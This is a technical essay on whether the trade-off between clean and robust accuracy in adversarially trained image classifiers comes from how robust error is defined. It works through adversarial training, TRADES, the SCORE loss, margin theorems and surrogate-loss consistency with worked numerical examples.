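# Is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy an artifact of how robust error is defined?

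## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-studied adversarial examples target image classifiers, neural networks that use a picture's pixels to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported in 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice could change the class such a network assigns. Researchers have since learned to train networks that resist these changes, but those networks usually do worse on unaltered pictures. Researchers still dispute whether that loss is inherent in the task or comes from how they define the goal. Tianyu Pang and co-authors at Tsinghua University and Sea AI Lab argued in 2022 that it may come from a badly chosen definition of robust error.

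### Two error rates

Write x for an image and y for its label. The perturbation set B(x) contains every input that an attacker may substitute for x, usually all points within some distance ε:

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

Most work measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of tiny colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Its usual ε is 8/255, so the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual ε is 4/255.

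A classifier of this kind outputs probabilities. For each class y it produces a number p_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and the numbers sum to one. The predicted label ŷ(x) is the class with the largest number. Then

clean error = E[ 1{ŷ(x) ≠ y} ]

robust error = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of 1{ŷ(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over images and labels from the process that generates the data, and 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is one minus clean error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. An image counts toward robust error if the classifier mislabels any point in B(x). Since x itself lies in B(x), robust error is never smaller than clean error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) called the difference boundary error, which is the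 share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently.

The formula compares every x′ with y, the label of the original image, and nobody checks whether y still describes x′.

Labels can also be uncertain. Suppose 90% of the images that look exactly like one blurry CIFAR-10 picture are labeled "cat" and 10% are labeled "dog". The true conditional distribution p_d(y|x) at that picture is then 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and its hard label, the most probable class, is cat. The Bayes classifier outputs the hard label of p_d(y|x) at every x, and no classifier has a lower clean error. But Zhang and colleagues constructed a distribution on which its robust error is 100%.

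### What training minimises

Researchers train networks by minimising a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the error, because no practical method minimises either error directly. Both errors are counts, and a tiny change in θ usually changes no predicted labels, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot use it. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, −log p_θ(y|x), which is zero when the model assigns the given label a probability of one and grows without limit as the label's probability approaches zero.

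A close relative compares two whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

and it is zero only when p and q agree. Take the blurry cat, with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that outputs 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.311, so the order matters. If p puts all its weight on one class, the formula collapses to cross-entropy. Both distributions in the example have the same hard label. The model already predicts the best possible class, and its loss is still above the minimum.

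Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and co-authors established in 2018, puts the attacker inside the loss:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of −log p_θ(y|x′) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Most implementations approximate the maximum by projected gradient descent. They start at a random point of B(x), compute how the loss depends on each pixel, move every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any pixel that has moved further than B(x) allows, and repeat. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten steps of 2/255 each. By their estimate, a training iteration then takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

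Zhang and colleagues split the objective in two. Their method, TRADES, solves

min over θ of E[ −log p_θ(y|x) + β · max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The other term measures how much the model's prediction can change within B(x), without using the label y. The weight β sets the balance between them. The original paper instead uses a parameter λ, which decreases as β increases. At β = 0 the method is ordinary training, while a very large β pushes the model towards predictions that stay constant throughout B(x).

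Raising β puts more weight on stability, which should lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, but it can lower both. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 at five values of β. Between β = 2 and β = 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%, after a slight peak of 71.31% at β = 3.

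### The measured conflict

Nobody can check every point of B(x), so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a model and counting the images it still classifies correctly. This estimate is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have succeeded on more images. AutoAttack reduces the guesswork by using a fixed set of four attacks: two refined versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that needs no gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard evaluates models with AutoAttack, and its maintainers also accept results from attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular defence.

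In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added operators to the leading CIFAR-10 model that replace any internal value close to its average with the average itself. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operators are flat around the average, so they pass no gradient back there, which handicaps gradient-based attacks. An attack that replaced the flat part with a smooth approximation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified model.

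Since the early results, most progress has come from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million synthetic pictures from image generators. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic pictures and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogues all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest of which dates from 2024.

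| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.78 | 0.0 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (2019) | 84.92 | 53.08 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, leaderboard's first place | 93.68 | 73.71 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, large vision transformer | 95.76 | 74.97 | Wu and colleagues |
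| ImageNet, leaderboard's first place | 78.80 | 62.12 | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, billion-image training | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues |

The leaderboard's ImageNet figure calls for caution because it also comes from the MeanSparse operator, this time applied to a network called Swin-L. Swin-L scored 59.56% without the operator, and given what happened on CIFAR-10, that lower number is probably the safer one. Sampling also adds noise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists Swin-L without the operator at 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points on ImageNet deserve little weight.

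The results in the first three rows led people to see a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Training for robustness lowered a network's clean accuracy from roughly 95% to roughly 85% and raised its accuracy under attack from roughly zero to roughly 50%. The later rows look much better, and the transformer even has higher clean accuracy than the standard network. But that comparison favors the transformer, because the standard network is an older design trained without the extra data, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10.

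Bunzel's catalogue allows a fairer comparison, between each robust model and an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. About half of the matches are approximate. Many of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts were not trained on, so the true gap may well be larger. The gap has still narrowed over time on ImageNet, where the average robust model trailed the best ordinary one by 25 points in 2019 and by just under 14 in 2024.

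On this evidence, scale has not removed the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% as the model and its training data grew, and accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. But when robust training is compared with ordinary training at the same scale, a gap remains. Nor can scale plausibly eliminate robust error. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to dozens of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

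Some of the accuracy lost in robust training also seems to bring no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened or removed the training attack on only those CIFAR-10 images whose predicted label an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual ε. The network's robustness hardly changed, but its clean accuracy varied with the setting and improved under a suitable one. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness. The network was small, and the result does not show how much of the gap at the frontier is avoidable. It does suggest that standard robust training falls short of the best attainable trade-off, which is consistent with the idea that something in its objective is wrong.

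### Test error and training loss

"Robust error" has two meanings in this literature, and the dispute turns on keeping them apart. In testing, it is the 0-1 count defined above, the quantity that AutoAttack estimates. In training, it is a surrogate loss. Pang and co-authors direct their criticism at a loss they call R_Madry, the standard robust loss:

R_Madry = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

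When every image has only one possible label, this is the adversarial-training objective from above.

The worst-case cross-entropy in bits is never below the robust 0-1 error. If a model mislabels x′, some other class has at least as much probability as y, so p_θ(y|x′) is at most one half and −log₂ p_θ(y|x′) is at least 1. Driving the loss to zero would therefore drive the error to zero too, but the error can be zero when the loss is not. For example, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 throughout B(x) makes no robust errors on that image, yet its loss there is 0.74 bits.

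Real networks can also gain robust accuracy while their confidence becomes a worse guide to which of their answers are wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods and found several that had this effect, which a leaderboard that only counts correct labels doesn't measure.

Flaws in the test error and flaws in the training loss therefore require different fixes. If B(x) contains images that y no longer describes, the 0-1 count treats a correct classifier's answers as errors, and the scoring has to change because no new training method can help. If the scoring is sound and the loss is flawed, a better loss should raise clean and robust accuracy under the existing measures. Pang and co-authors' replacement, SCORE, changes the loss, and RobustBench lists their best CIFAR-10 model at 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust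 accuracy by the usual count. A flaw in the loss can lower accuracy by that count only if it changes which class the model ranks first, so underconfidence alone has no effect.

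## The argument that standard robust training aims at the wrong target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict between clean and robust accuracy to a single symbol in the training loss. The standard robust loss compares the model's prediction at an altered image x′ with the true label distribution at the original image x. Their replacement compares it with the true label distribution at x′ itself:

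R_Madry = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

R_SCORE = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(·|x′) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

SCORE, short for "self-consistent robust error", differs from the standard loss only in its target. The target changes with x′ in SCORE but stays fixed at p_d(·|x) in the standard loss.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows, with "the truth" short for the true conditional distribution p_d.

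1. The standard robust loss is zero only if the model's prediction at every x′ in B(x) equals p_d(·|x), the truth at the original image.
2. The truth varies within B(x), at least for some images. A model that outputs the truth everywhere then has a positive loss, and in general some other model has a lower one.
3. A sound definition of error gives the truth the lowest possible error.
4. So the standard robust loss is not a sound definition of robust error.
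5. The target should therefore be p_d(·|x′), because the truth then has a loss of zero.

The first premise follows from the definition of KL divergence. Pang and colleagues call the standard requirement local invariance, because a model that met it would make the same prediction throughout B(x). They call SCORE's requirement local equivariance. Mathematicians usually call a function equivariant when a change to its input, such as a rotation, produces a matching change in its output. Here it means only that the prediction at each point should match the truth at that point, and so change wherever the truth changes. If a blurry picture is 90% cat and a slightly altered copy is 60% cat, the model should output 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the copy. Where the truth is constant, the two requirements are the same.

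The second premise is a claim about data that could be false. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that in the opposite case, where every point of B(x) has the same label distribution, ordinary and robust training have the same best solution given unlimited data. So how bad the fixed target is depends on how much the true label distribution varies within B(x).

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, had already reached a similar diagnosis and offered some evidence that the true label distribution does change when an image is altered. Suppose an alteration turns pictures that are certainly cats into pictures that are 90% cat. If every altered picture keeps the label "cat", as it does in adversarial training, about 10% of those labels are wrong. To look for this effect, Dong and colleagues built a fixed set of adversarially altered CIFAR-10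 images and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. The network overfitted, meaning that its test error began to rise during training. Random noise caused no overfitting, even at a radius of 80/255. Wrong labels would produce this pattern. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not measure the true label distribution of any altered image, and the overfitting was prominent only at fairly large perturbations, such as 16/255, twice the usual ε.

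The third premise has a long history in statistics, where a loss such as cross-entropy is called "proper" if the truth minimises its expected value. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, applied much the same test to the robust 0-1 error three years before SCORE. One of their cases is the parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether a chosen subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the subset changes the correct label, so under the usual definition even the correct function has a robust error of 100%.

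The earlier premises are not enough to support the fifth step. Ordinary training also has the truth as its best solution, so the third premise alone gives no reason to choose SCORE over the plain clean loss. Pang and colleagues keep the maximum over B(x) because, they argue, training on the worst point near each image extracts more information from a limited sample.

### Two images with different truths

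Suppose the data contain only two equally likely images, a and b, each in the other's perturbation set. The true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. An exact model outputs these probabilities, while a flat model outputs 0.75 at both images.

The truthful model's standard robust loss averages 0.269. When x is a, the target is 0.9 and the worst prediction in B(a) is the 0.6 at b, which gives a divergence of 0.226. When x is b, the target is 0.6 and the worst prediction is the 0.9 at a, which gives 0.311. The flat model's divergences are 0.072 from the target of 0.9 and 0.054 from the target of 0.6, which average 0.063. So the flat model has less than a quarter of the truthful model's loss, even though it is wrong at both points.

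No model has a lower loss than the flat one. The maximum divergence over {a, b} is at least the divergence at a, so the loss is at least the average of the divergences from 0.9 and from 0.6 to the model's output at a. That average is smallest when the output is 0.75, the mean of the two targets. The same reasoning applies at b. More data or a larger network would only bring the model's outputs closer to 0.75.

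Under SCORE, the truthful model's loss is zero because its prediction matches the target at each point. The flat model's loss is 0.072 because its worst point is *a*, regardless of which image comes first.

| Model | Standard robust loss | SCORE | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.75 at both points) | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| Truthful (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.269 | 0 | 1.613 |

TRADES has the same bias, even though its stability term compares two of the model's own predictions and so sets no fixed target for x′. The truthful model's clean term is zero and its stability term averages 0.269, so its loss is 1.613 at β = 6, the value Pang and colleagues used in their basic experiments. The flat model's loss is just its clean term, 0.063. (The table measures the clean term with KL divergence. Cross-entropy would add 0.499 to both losses.) The flat model has the lower loss for any β above about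 0.24. The best model at β = 6 is nearly flat, with outputs of about 0.757 at a and 0.745 at b.

All of these models rank class 1 first at both points, so the example shows distorted probabilities and no loss of accuracy.

Pang and colleagues attribute the distortion to the fixed target, not to KL divergence, which only measures the distance from it. Their definition of SCORE also uses KL divergence. If squared error replaces KL divergence in the example and the target stays fixed, the flat model still has the lower, and so better, score, at 0.045 against 0.18 for the truthful model. Pang and colleagues do use squared error in their experiments, and one of their conference slides reads "Goodbye KL divergence!", but they switched because SCORE is impractical to minimise directly and certain other measures of distance allow them to bound it.

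Pang and colleagues' argument survives, but one step in their presentation is too quick. They treat R_Madry as equivalent, for gradient-based training, to the adversarial training objective of Madry and co-authors, because sums and gradients can be interchanged. But sums and maxima can't be, as they acknowledge. In the original objective, the attacker knows the label before choosing x′ and can pick a different x′ for each label. In R_Madry, the attacker chooses x′ after the loss is averaged over the possible labels. In the two-point example, an attacker who knows the label raises the truthful model's loss from 0.269 to 0.460 and leaves the flat model's at 0.063, excluding the loss that no model can avoid. The original objective therefore penalises the truthful model even more than R_Madry does.

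### The one-dimensional demonstrations

Pang and colleagues also ran two small experiments on data they had designed, so they knew the exact distribution. Each input is a single number x, and B(x) contains every number within 1 of x. Five-sixths of the data belong to class 0 and follow a broad bell curve centred at −1. The rest belong to class 1 and follow a narrower bell curve centred at 1.

In one experiment, Pang and colleagues drew 60,000 training pairs and trained a small network with two hidden layers for 500 steps. Its predictions converged to a curve that differed from the true one under the standard robust loss, but came close to the true curve under SCORE. They attributed the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity. A shortage of data can't explain the difference between the two losses, because 60,000 pairs are ample for a problem with one input. The experiment confirms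 the second premise for this distribution.

However, this example has no conflict between clean and robust accuracy for SCORE to resolve. With these two bell curves, class 0 is more likely than class 1 at every x. A model that always answers "class 0" therefore has the lowest possible clean error, and no attack can change its answer.

The other experiment used just six training pairs, to imitate the shortage of data in real problems, and compared ordinary training with both robust losses. Pang and colleagues report that SCORE improved sample efficiency, combining the benefits of worst-case training with the right target. But ordinary training evaluates the model only at the six sampled inputs, while SCORE also uses the true distribution p_d at every point within 1 of them, which could cover as much as 12 of the 13 units plotted. Some of the improvement probably came from this extra information.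 Pang and colleagues note that they assumed access to p_d in these demonstrations and that nobody has such access in practice.

### Is the reconciliation true by stipulation?

A truthful model has a SCORE of zero for any data distribution and any perturbation set B(x). Pang and colleagues present this generality as an advantage and point out that B(x) could be an arbitrary set. Suppose B(x) contains every possible image. An attacker could swap a cat for a dog, and the truthful model would still count as perfectly robust, because it would correctly call the dog a dog. Under this definition, robustness and truth cannot conflict, whatever the facts about images are. The absence of a conflict under SCORE is therefore no evidence that the conflict people measured was an illusion.

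An earlier paper, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), reached a similar result by redefining robustness relative to a reference classifier. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, every model that minimises the combined 0-1 objective is also a Bayes classifier, however much weight robustness receives. The theorem is correct, but the result depends mostly on the choice of reference.

Someone who thinks the conflict is real can reject the third premise. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguished robustness as fidelity to the correct function, including at altered inputs, from robustness as low sensitivity of a model's output to corruption of its input. SCORE belongs with fidelity, and the standard robust loss is closer to sensitivity. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) stipulates, contrary to SCORE, that robustness is orthogonal to accuracy. On that view, a truthful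 model can be less than optimally robust without paradox, because stability is a separate good and gaining it may require giving up some accuracy.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues later argued, in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), that the choice between the two definitions should depend on the problem. Requiring a constant answer may suit problems where wide margins separate the classes, while requiring fidelity may suit problems where much of the data lies near a boundary. That seems right, and it weakens the third premise, which assumes that robust training has the same goal as ordinary supervised learning. That assumption is a large part of what is in dispute.

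Pang and colleagues have two replies. The first is that a definition under which the truth isn't optimal contradicts the basic preconditions of supervised learning, but this mostly restates the premise. The second, which is better, is that they changed the training loss and left the test alone. They assume that the correct class stays the same throughout B(x), in which case the 0-1 version of SCORE equals the usual robust error. They could therefore evaluate their models with AutoAttack, as other papers do.

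On this account, it is reasonable to want the most probable class to stay the same within B(x), but the standard robust loss goes further and requires every probability to stay the same, which Pang and colleagues call "an overcorrection towards smoothness". The two-point example supports them on this point. Even for someone who cares only about stable predictions, the flat model is no better than the truthful one, which already predicts class 1 at both points.

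The argument's claim that SCORE reconciles robustness with accuracy is true by definition. Its other claim, that the fixed target makes real networks less accurate, is empirical and could turn out to be false.

### The truth where no natural data lie

SCORE requires a value for p_d(y|x′) at every point an attacker might choose. By definition, p_d(y|x′) is the joint density of x′ and y divided by the density of x′. If the natural process never produces x′, this is zero divided by zero. The natural process may well never produce an image that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel.

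Another problem arises if the manifold hypothesis holds, meaning that real data concentrate on low-dimensional surfaces within the space of all possible pixel values. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) explains that the gradient of the log data density is then undefined. Minimising SCORE with the usual methods requires this gradient, because the target changes as the attacker changes x′. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradient with a generative model. The model could produce high-quality images, but its gradient estimates were too noisy for training a classifier, and they abandoned the attempt.

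Adding a little random noise to the data solves the mathematical problem, because the noisy data cover the whole space. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, the gradient estimator's training loss converged only after slight noise was added to the images. But what counts as the truth at an unnatural image then depends partly on the kind of noise added.

Gourdeau and colleagues gave an example in 2019 in which no amount of natural data is enough to identify the correct labeling rule. Suppose that the first two bits of every natural input are equal. One rule labels inputs by the first bit and another labels them by the second. Both rules fit all natural data perfectly, but they disagree once an attacker flips one of the two bits. Any model must therefore have a robust error of at least 50% against one of the rules.

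This creates a dilemma for SCORE. Suppose natural images cover every point of B(x). *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) notes that if the distribution covers the whole input space, the correct function always minimises the fidelity version of robust error. But ordinary training, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, would also find that function, so SCORE could help only while data are limited. If natural images instead leave gaps in B(x), SCORE constrains the model at points that ordinary training leaves unconstrained, which is what a defence needs, but the data supply no target there.

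An obvious solution is to define p_d(cat|x′) as the share of people who would call x′ a cat, whether or not x′ could occur naturally. This won't work for all inputs. In the 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues cite an old finding that when a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters as queries, they often looked meaningless to human labelers. However, those queries could come from anywhere in the input space, and a change of 8/255 per pixel usually leaves a cat recognisable.

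But this way out makes the second premise harder to defend. If people can barely see the alteration, they will probably label x and x′ in nearly the same proportions, so the fixed target will be nearly correct. If the true probabilities in the two-point example were 0.90 and 0.88, the flat model would output 0.89 and be wrong by only 0.01. The fixed target does serious damage only if the true probabilities change substantially within perturbation sets so small that people hardly notice the alterations. That could happen for ambiguous images, but it needs evidence.

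Another reply is to choose B(x) differently. Pang and colleagues suggest that the set could contain images with a similar meaning to x. If these were all natural images, the truth would be defined throughout the set. But the set would then describe a much weaker attacker. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* points out that unnatural inputs matter more when the threat is a malicious attack, and a malicious attacker has no reason to stick to natural images.

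Other definitions that measure error against the truth have the same difficulty. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a loss that requires a constant label around x only as far as a suitable Bayes classifier's label is constant. That classifier's robust loss then equals its ordinary loss. But because the proposed loss depends on the Bayes classifier, it cannot be estimated straightforwardly from a sample. The usual robust error's fixed target may be wrong, but computing the error at x requires only the model and the label of x.

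### What remains with finite data

Pang and colleagues concede that an empirical trade-off still exists. They claim to reconcile robustness and accuracy only on average over the full distribution p_d, and they accept that too little training data can make the two conflict whatever loss is used. They saw this effect in the six-pair experiment, both with ordinary training and with SCORE. They claim that SCORE's solution will approach the truth as the data grow.

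The standard robust loss does not offer this prospect when the truth varies. In the two-point example, more data only make the model more certain to output 0.75. The fixed target therefore causes an error that more data cannot remove, in addition to the errors that more data can remove. Both kinds would lower accuracy on a leaderboard, however, and the argument for SCORE provides no way to tell how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from each.

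## Whether the wrong target changes the predicted label

The flat and truthful models in the two-point example both rank class 1 first everywhere, so both have a clean error of 25% and a robust error of 25%. The fixed target can explain the accuracy that robust networks lose only if it changes which class ranks first. Pang and colleagues do not prove that it does. They "suppose" that the mismatch between the standard loss's optimum and the truth is one of the essential reasons for the trade-off.

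With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, that supposition fails provided the Bayes classifier's label is constant within every perturbation set (the label-invariance condition).

### Averages keep a shared label

Start with an attacker who ignores the model and moves each input by a fixed rule. Several inputs may land on the same point x′. Let w(x) be the share of arrivals at x′ that come from x, and let p̄ be the average of their true distributions, p̄ = Σ_x w(x) p_d(·|x). Then for any prediction q at x′,

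Σ_x w(x) KL( p_d(·|x) ‖ q ) = Σ_x w(x) KL( p_d(·|x) ‖ p̄ ) + KL( p̄ ‖ q )

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p̄. So the best prediction at x′ is the average of the truths at the inputs that the attacker sends there, which is where the flat model's 0.75 came from.

If cat is the most probable class at each of those inputs, it is also the most probable class in the average of their distributions, so the label is right even if the probabilities are wrong. The label can be wrong when the inputs have different hard labels. Suppose one input is 55% cat and 45% dog, and another is 55% truck and 45% dog. Their equal mix is 45% dog and 27.5% each of cat and truck, so the best prediction is "dog", which is not the most probable class at either input.

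Label invariance rules such mixtures out. If x′ lies in B(x), the Bayes label at x′ equals the label at x, so all inputs that the attacker can move to x′ share a label. Two natural images with different hard labels must therefore lie more than 2ε apart, or the attacker could move both to a point halfway between them. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, 2ε is 16/255.

Real attackers react to the model, but the averaging argument can still apply. If the attacker may randomise, the loss is convex in the model's predictions and linear in the attacker's choices. For a finite set of inputs, the standard minimax theorem then gives a model and an attack that are each optimal against the other. This model minimises the standard robust loss and is also the best response to one fixed attack, as the averaging argument requires.

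The argument does not yet cover points that the attack never uses. Suppose we add a point c to the two-point example, and the attacker can reach it from b but not from a. Class 1 is the right label at c, though c never occurs naturally. A model that outputs 0.75 at a and b can output 0.44 at c without increasing R_Madry, because the divergence from b's target of 0.6 is 0.051 at c, below the 0.054 at b. This model minimises R_Madry, yet it mislabels c, which raises its robust error from 25% to 55%.

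Raising the output at c back to 0.75 doesn't increase the loss either. With two classes, wherever a model gives the shared label a probability below one half, raising it to one half or slightly more brings it closer to every relevant target, so the loss never rises. With more classes, one can let the attacker occasionally pick a point at random, so that every point has some chance of being picked, and then shrink the probability of a random pick to zero. In both cases, some minimiser of the standard loss keeps the Bayes label throughout every perturbation set. Its clean and robust errors both equal the Bayes classifier's clean error, which is the lowest either can be. But R_Madry can have other minimisers that are worse.

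The original objective of Madry and co-authors, which ordinary adversarial training uses, mostly closes this loophole. Its attacker sees the label, so it would move class-1 examples at b to c, raising the loss of the model above by 0.16. But this attacker can also move examples of the same input labeled cat to one place and those labeled dog to another. The mix of labels at x′ is then no longer a plain average of the original inputs' true label distributions.

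The model predicts the shared label here too. The attacker sends each label to a point where the model gives it the least probability. Suppose the shared label is cat, but at some of the points in use the model gives dog at least as much probability as cat. Call these points bad. If the attacker sends an input's dogs to a bad point, it must also send that input's cats to a bad point, because cat is no more probable, and dog no less probable, at the cats' destination than at the dogs'. Every such input has more cats than dogs, so the bad points together receive more cats than dogs. But the best prediction at each point matches the mix of labels that arrives there, so every bad point must receive at least as many dogs as cats. These totals contradict each other, so there are no bad points.

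Minimizing the TRADES loss also leaves the predicted label unchanged, at least with two classes. The true probability of the shared label never falls below some level slightly above one half. Raising every lower predicted probability to that level reduces the clean term, and it can't increase the stability term because it never moves two predictions further apart.

This result is a problem for the argument against the fixed target, because Pang and colleagues assume label invariance themselves. Under that assumption, the fixed target distorts the probabilities but does not reduce accuracy at the optimum. In their one-dimensional demonstration, for instance, the classifier that minimizes the standard loss must always predict class 0, as the Bayes classifier does.

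### The margin theorems and the two squares

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proved much of this for two classes in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, three years before SCORE. They also redefine robustness in that paper, but this result uses the usual kind of objective, the clean error plus λ times the extra error an attacker can cause. At λ = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. They call label invariance the margin condition and require it of only one Bayes classifier, which matters because Bayes classifiers may differ where there is no natural data.

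Their Theorem 2 uses the Bayes label of x as the target in the attack term, and Theorem 3 uses the random label y that comes with the data. In both cases, under the margin condition, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ. This holds for the 0-1 error. It also holds for the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes) if the true probabilities stay at least some fixed γ away from one half. The proof for the logistic loss resembles the raising argument above. If a model gives the Bayes label a probability below ½ + γ in some region, moving its score part of the way towards that level lowers the total loss, so the original model was not a minimiser.

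Theorem 4 covers the opposite case, where no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition. Above some value of λ, the minimisers are then no longer Bayes classifiers. Let p be the smallest share of inputs that violate the condition under any Bayes classifier. On those inputs an attacker turns at least half of the correct answers into wrong ones, so a Bayes classifier's objective is at least λp/2. An attacker cannot change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so that classifier's objective is at most 1, which is lower than any Bayes classifier's once λ exceeds 2/p. Since p is at most 1, this threshold is never below 2, so the proof does not cover ordinary adversarial training, where λ = 1.

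Theorem 4 concerns only objectives built from the 0-1 error, so the surrogate loss does not cause the drop in accuracy there. If the true probability at b in the two-point example is changed from 0.6 to 0.2, the flat model outputs 0.55 and mislabels b, which raises clean error from 15% to 45%. But the flat model also has the lower robust 0-1 error, at 45% against 100% for the Bayes classifier. Minimizing a loss that tracked robust 0-1 error perfectly would therefore reduce clean accuracy by the same amount.

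Suggala and colleagues checked the theorems on synthetic data. Inputs are distributed uniformly over two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). In the right-hand square 70% of labels are +1, and in the left-hand square 70% are −1, so no classifier has a clean error below 0.3. The squares are 2 apart, so label invariance holds in the ℓ∞ norm up to ε = 1. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples with the logistic loss at several values of λ. Clean error stayed at 0.3 for every ε up to 1. For larger ε, it rose when λ was large, but the classifier remained Bayes-optimal when λ was small.

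With the 0-1 count, crossing the threshold need not hurt at once. For ε slightly above 1, the attacker can push only the inputs nearest the gap across the middle line, and the Bayes classifier's robust error is 0.3 + 0.35(ε − 1). A constant answer has an error of 0.5. At λ = 1, giving up clean accuracy therefore helps only when ε exceeds about 1.57.

However, the experiment is an easy test of the surrogate. The true probabilities are constant within each square, so for ε up to 1 the fixed target is exactly right at every natural point the attacker can reach. The experiment does not test the case that worries Pang and colleagues, in which the probabilities vary but the label stays the same, and the evidence for that case comes from the proofs.

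### Does minimising the loss minimise the error?

In a separate literature, statisticians study this question without assuming label invariance. They call a surrogate loss consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose loss approaches the minimum also has an error that approaches the minimum. For two classes, write the loss as φ(yf), where y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f gives the predicted class. If f is the log-odds, cross-entropy is the convex function φ(α) = ln(1 + e^−α). In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as cross-entropy does.

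This guarantee fails when there is an attacker, because no convex loss is adversarially consistent, as Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a short counterexample adapted from that work in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Both classes follow the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same class. Suppose instead that a model's score is 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, its loss approaches the minimum, ln 2. But its robust error is 100% for every n, because the model predicts +1 at the centre and −1 elsewhere, so the attacker can always move an input to a point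 that the model misclassifies.

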